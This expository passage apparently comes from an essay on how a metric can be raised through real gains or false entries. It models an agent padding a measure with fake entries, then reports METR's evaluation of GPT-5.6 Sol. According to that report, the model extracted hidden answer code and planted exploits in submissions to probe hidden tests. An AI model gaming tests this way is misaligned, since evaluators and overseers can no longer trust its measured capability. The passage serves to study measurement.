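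In a real shop, each further lasting sale is probably harder to get than the last, while false entries stay easy. Suppose raising V by v units takes v² units of effort and each unit of E takes 4. The agent raises V by 2, at which point a little more V takes as much effort as a little more E, and then raises only E. Two units of the increase are real when X has risen by 3, and still only two when it has risen by 100. A trial in which the agent is told to raise X a little would therefore make it look much more useful than it would be if told to raise X a lot.

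If we measure distance by improbability, the nearest micro-state is the most probable one with the required X. In the heavy-tailed example, V is then about 0.4 at x = 10, almost the same as under the conditional rule, and it again falls towards zero as x grows.

The agreement rule gives no answer, whether x is 1 or 1,000, because X can be raised by adding to V or to E, and only adding to V raises V. If neither part may fall, raising X by Δ raises V by between 0 and Δ. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so this range is the same for normal and heavy-tailed errors. The manager therefore can't learn from the rule that, with a heavy-tailed error, the likely results concentrate towards the bottom of the range as Δ grows.

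### One model, three time horizons

Scores on AI benchmarks can also have several realizations, because a model can pass a task either by solving it or by exploiting a flaw in the test. This made a large difference when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

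METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

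| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The same attempts produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on which ways of passing we accept. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a high time horizon. This doesn't test the rules, because METR was measuring the model's performance, not setting its score to a chosen value.

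METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could find a different mix of solved and exploited tasks with the same model.
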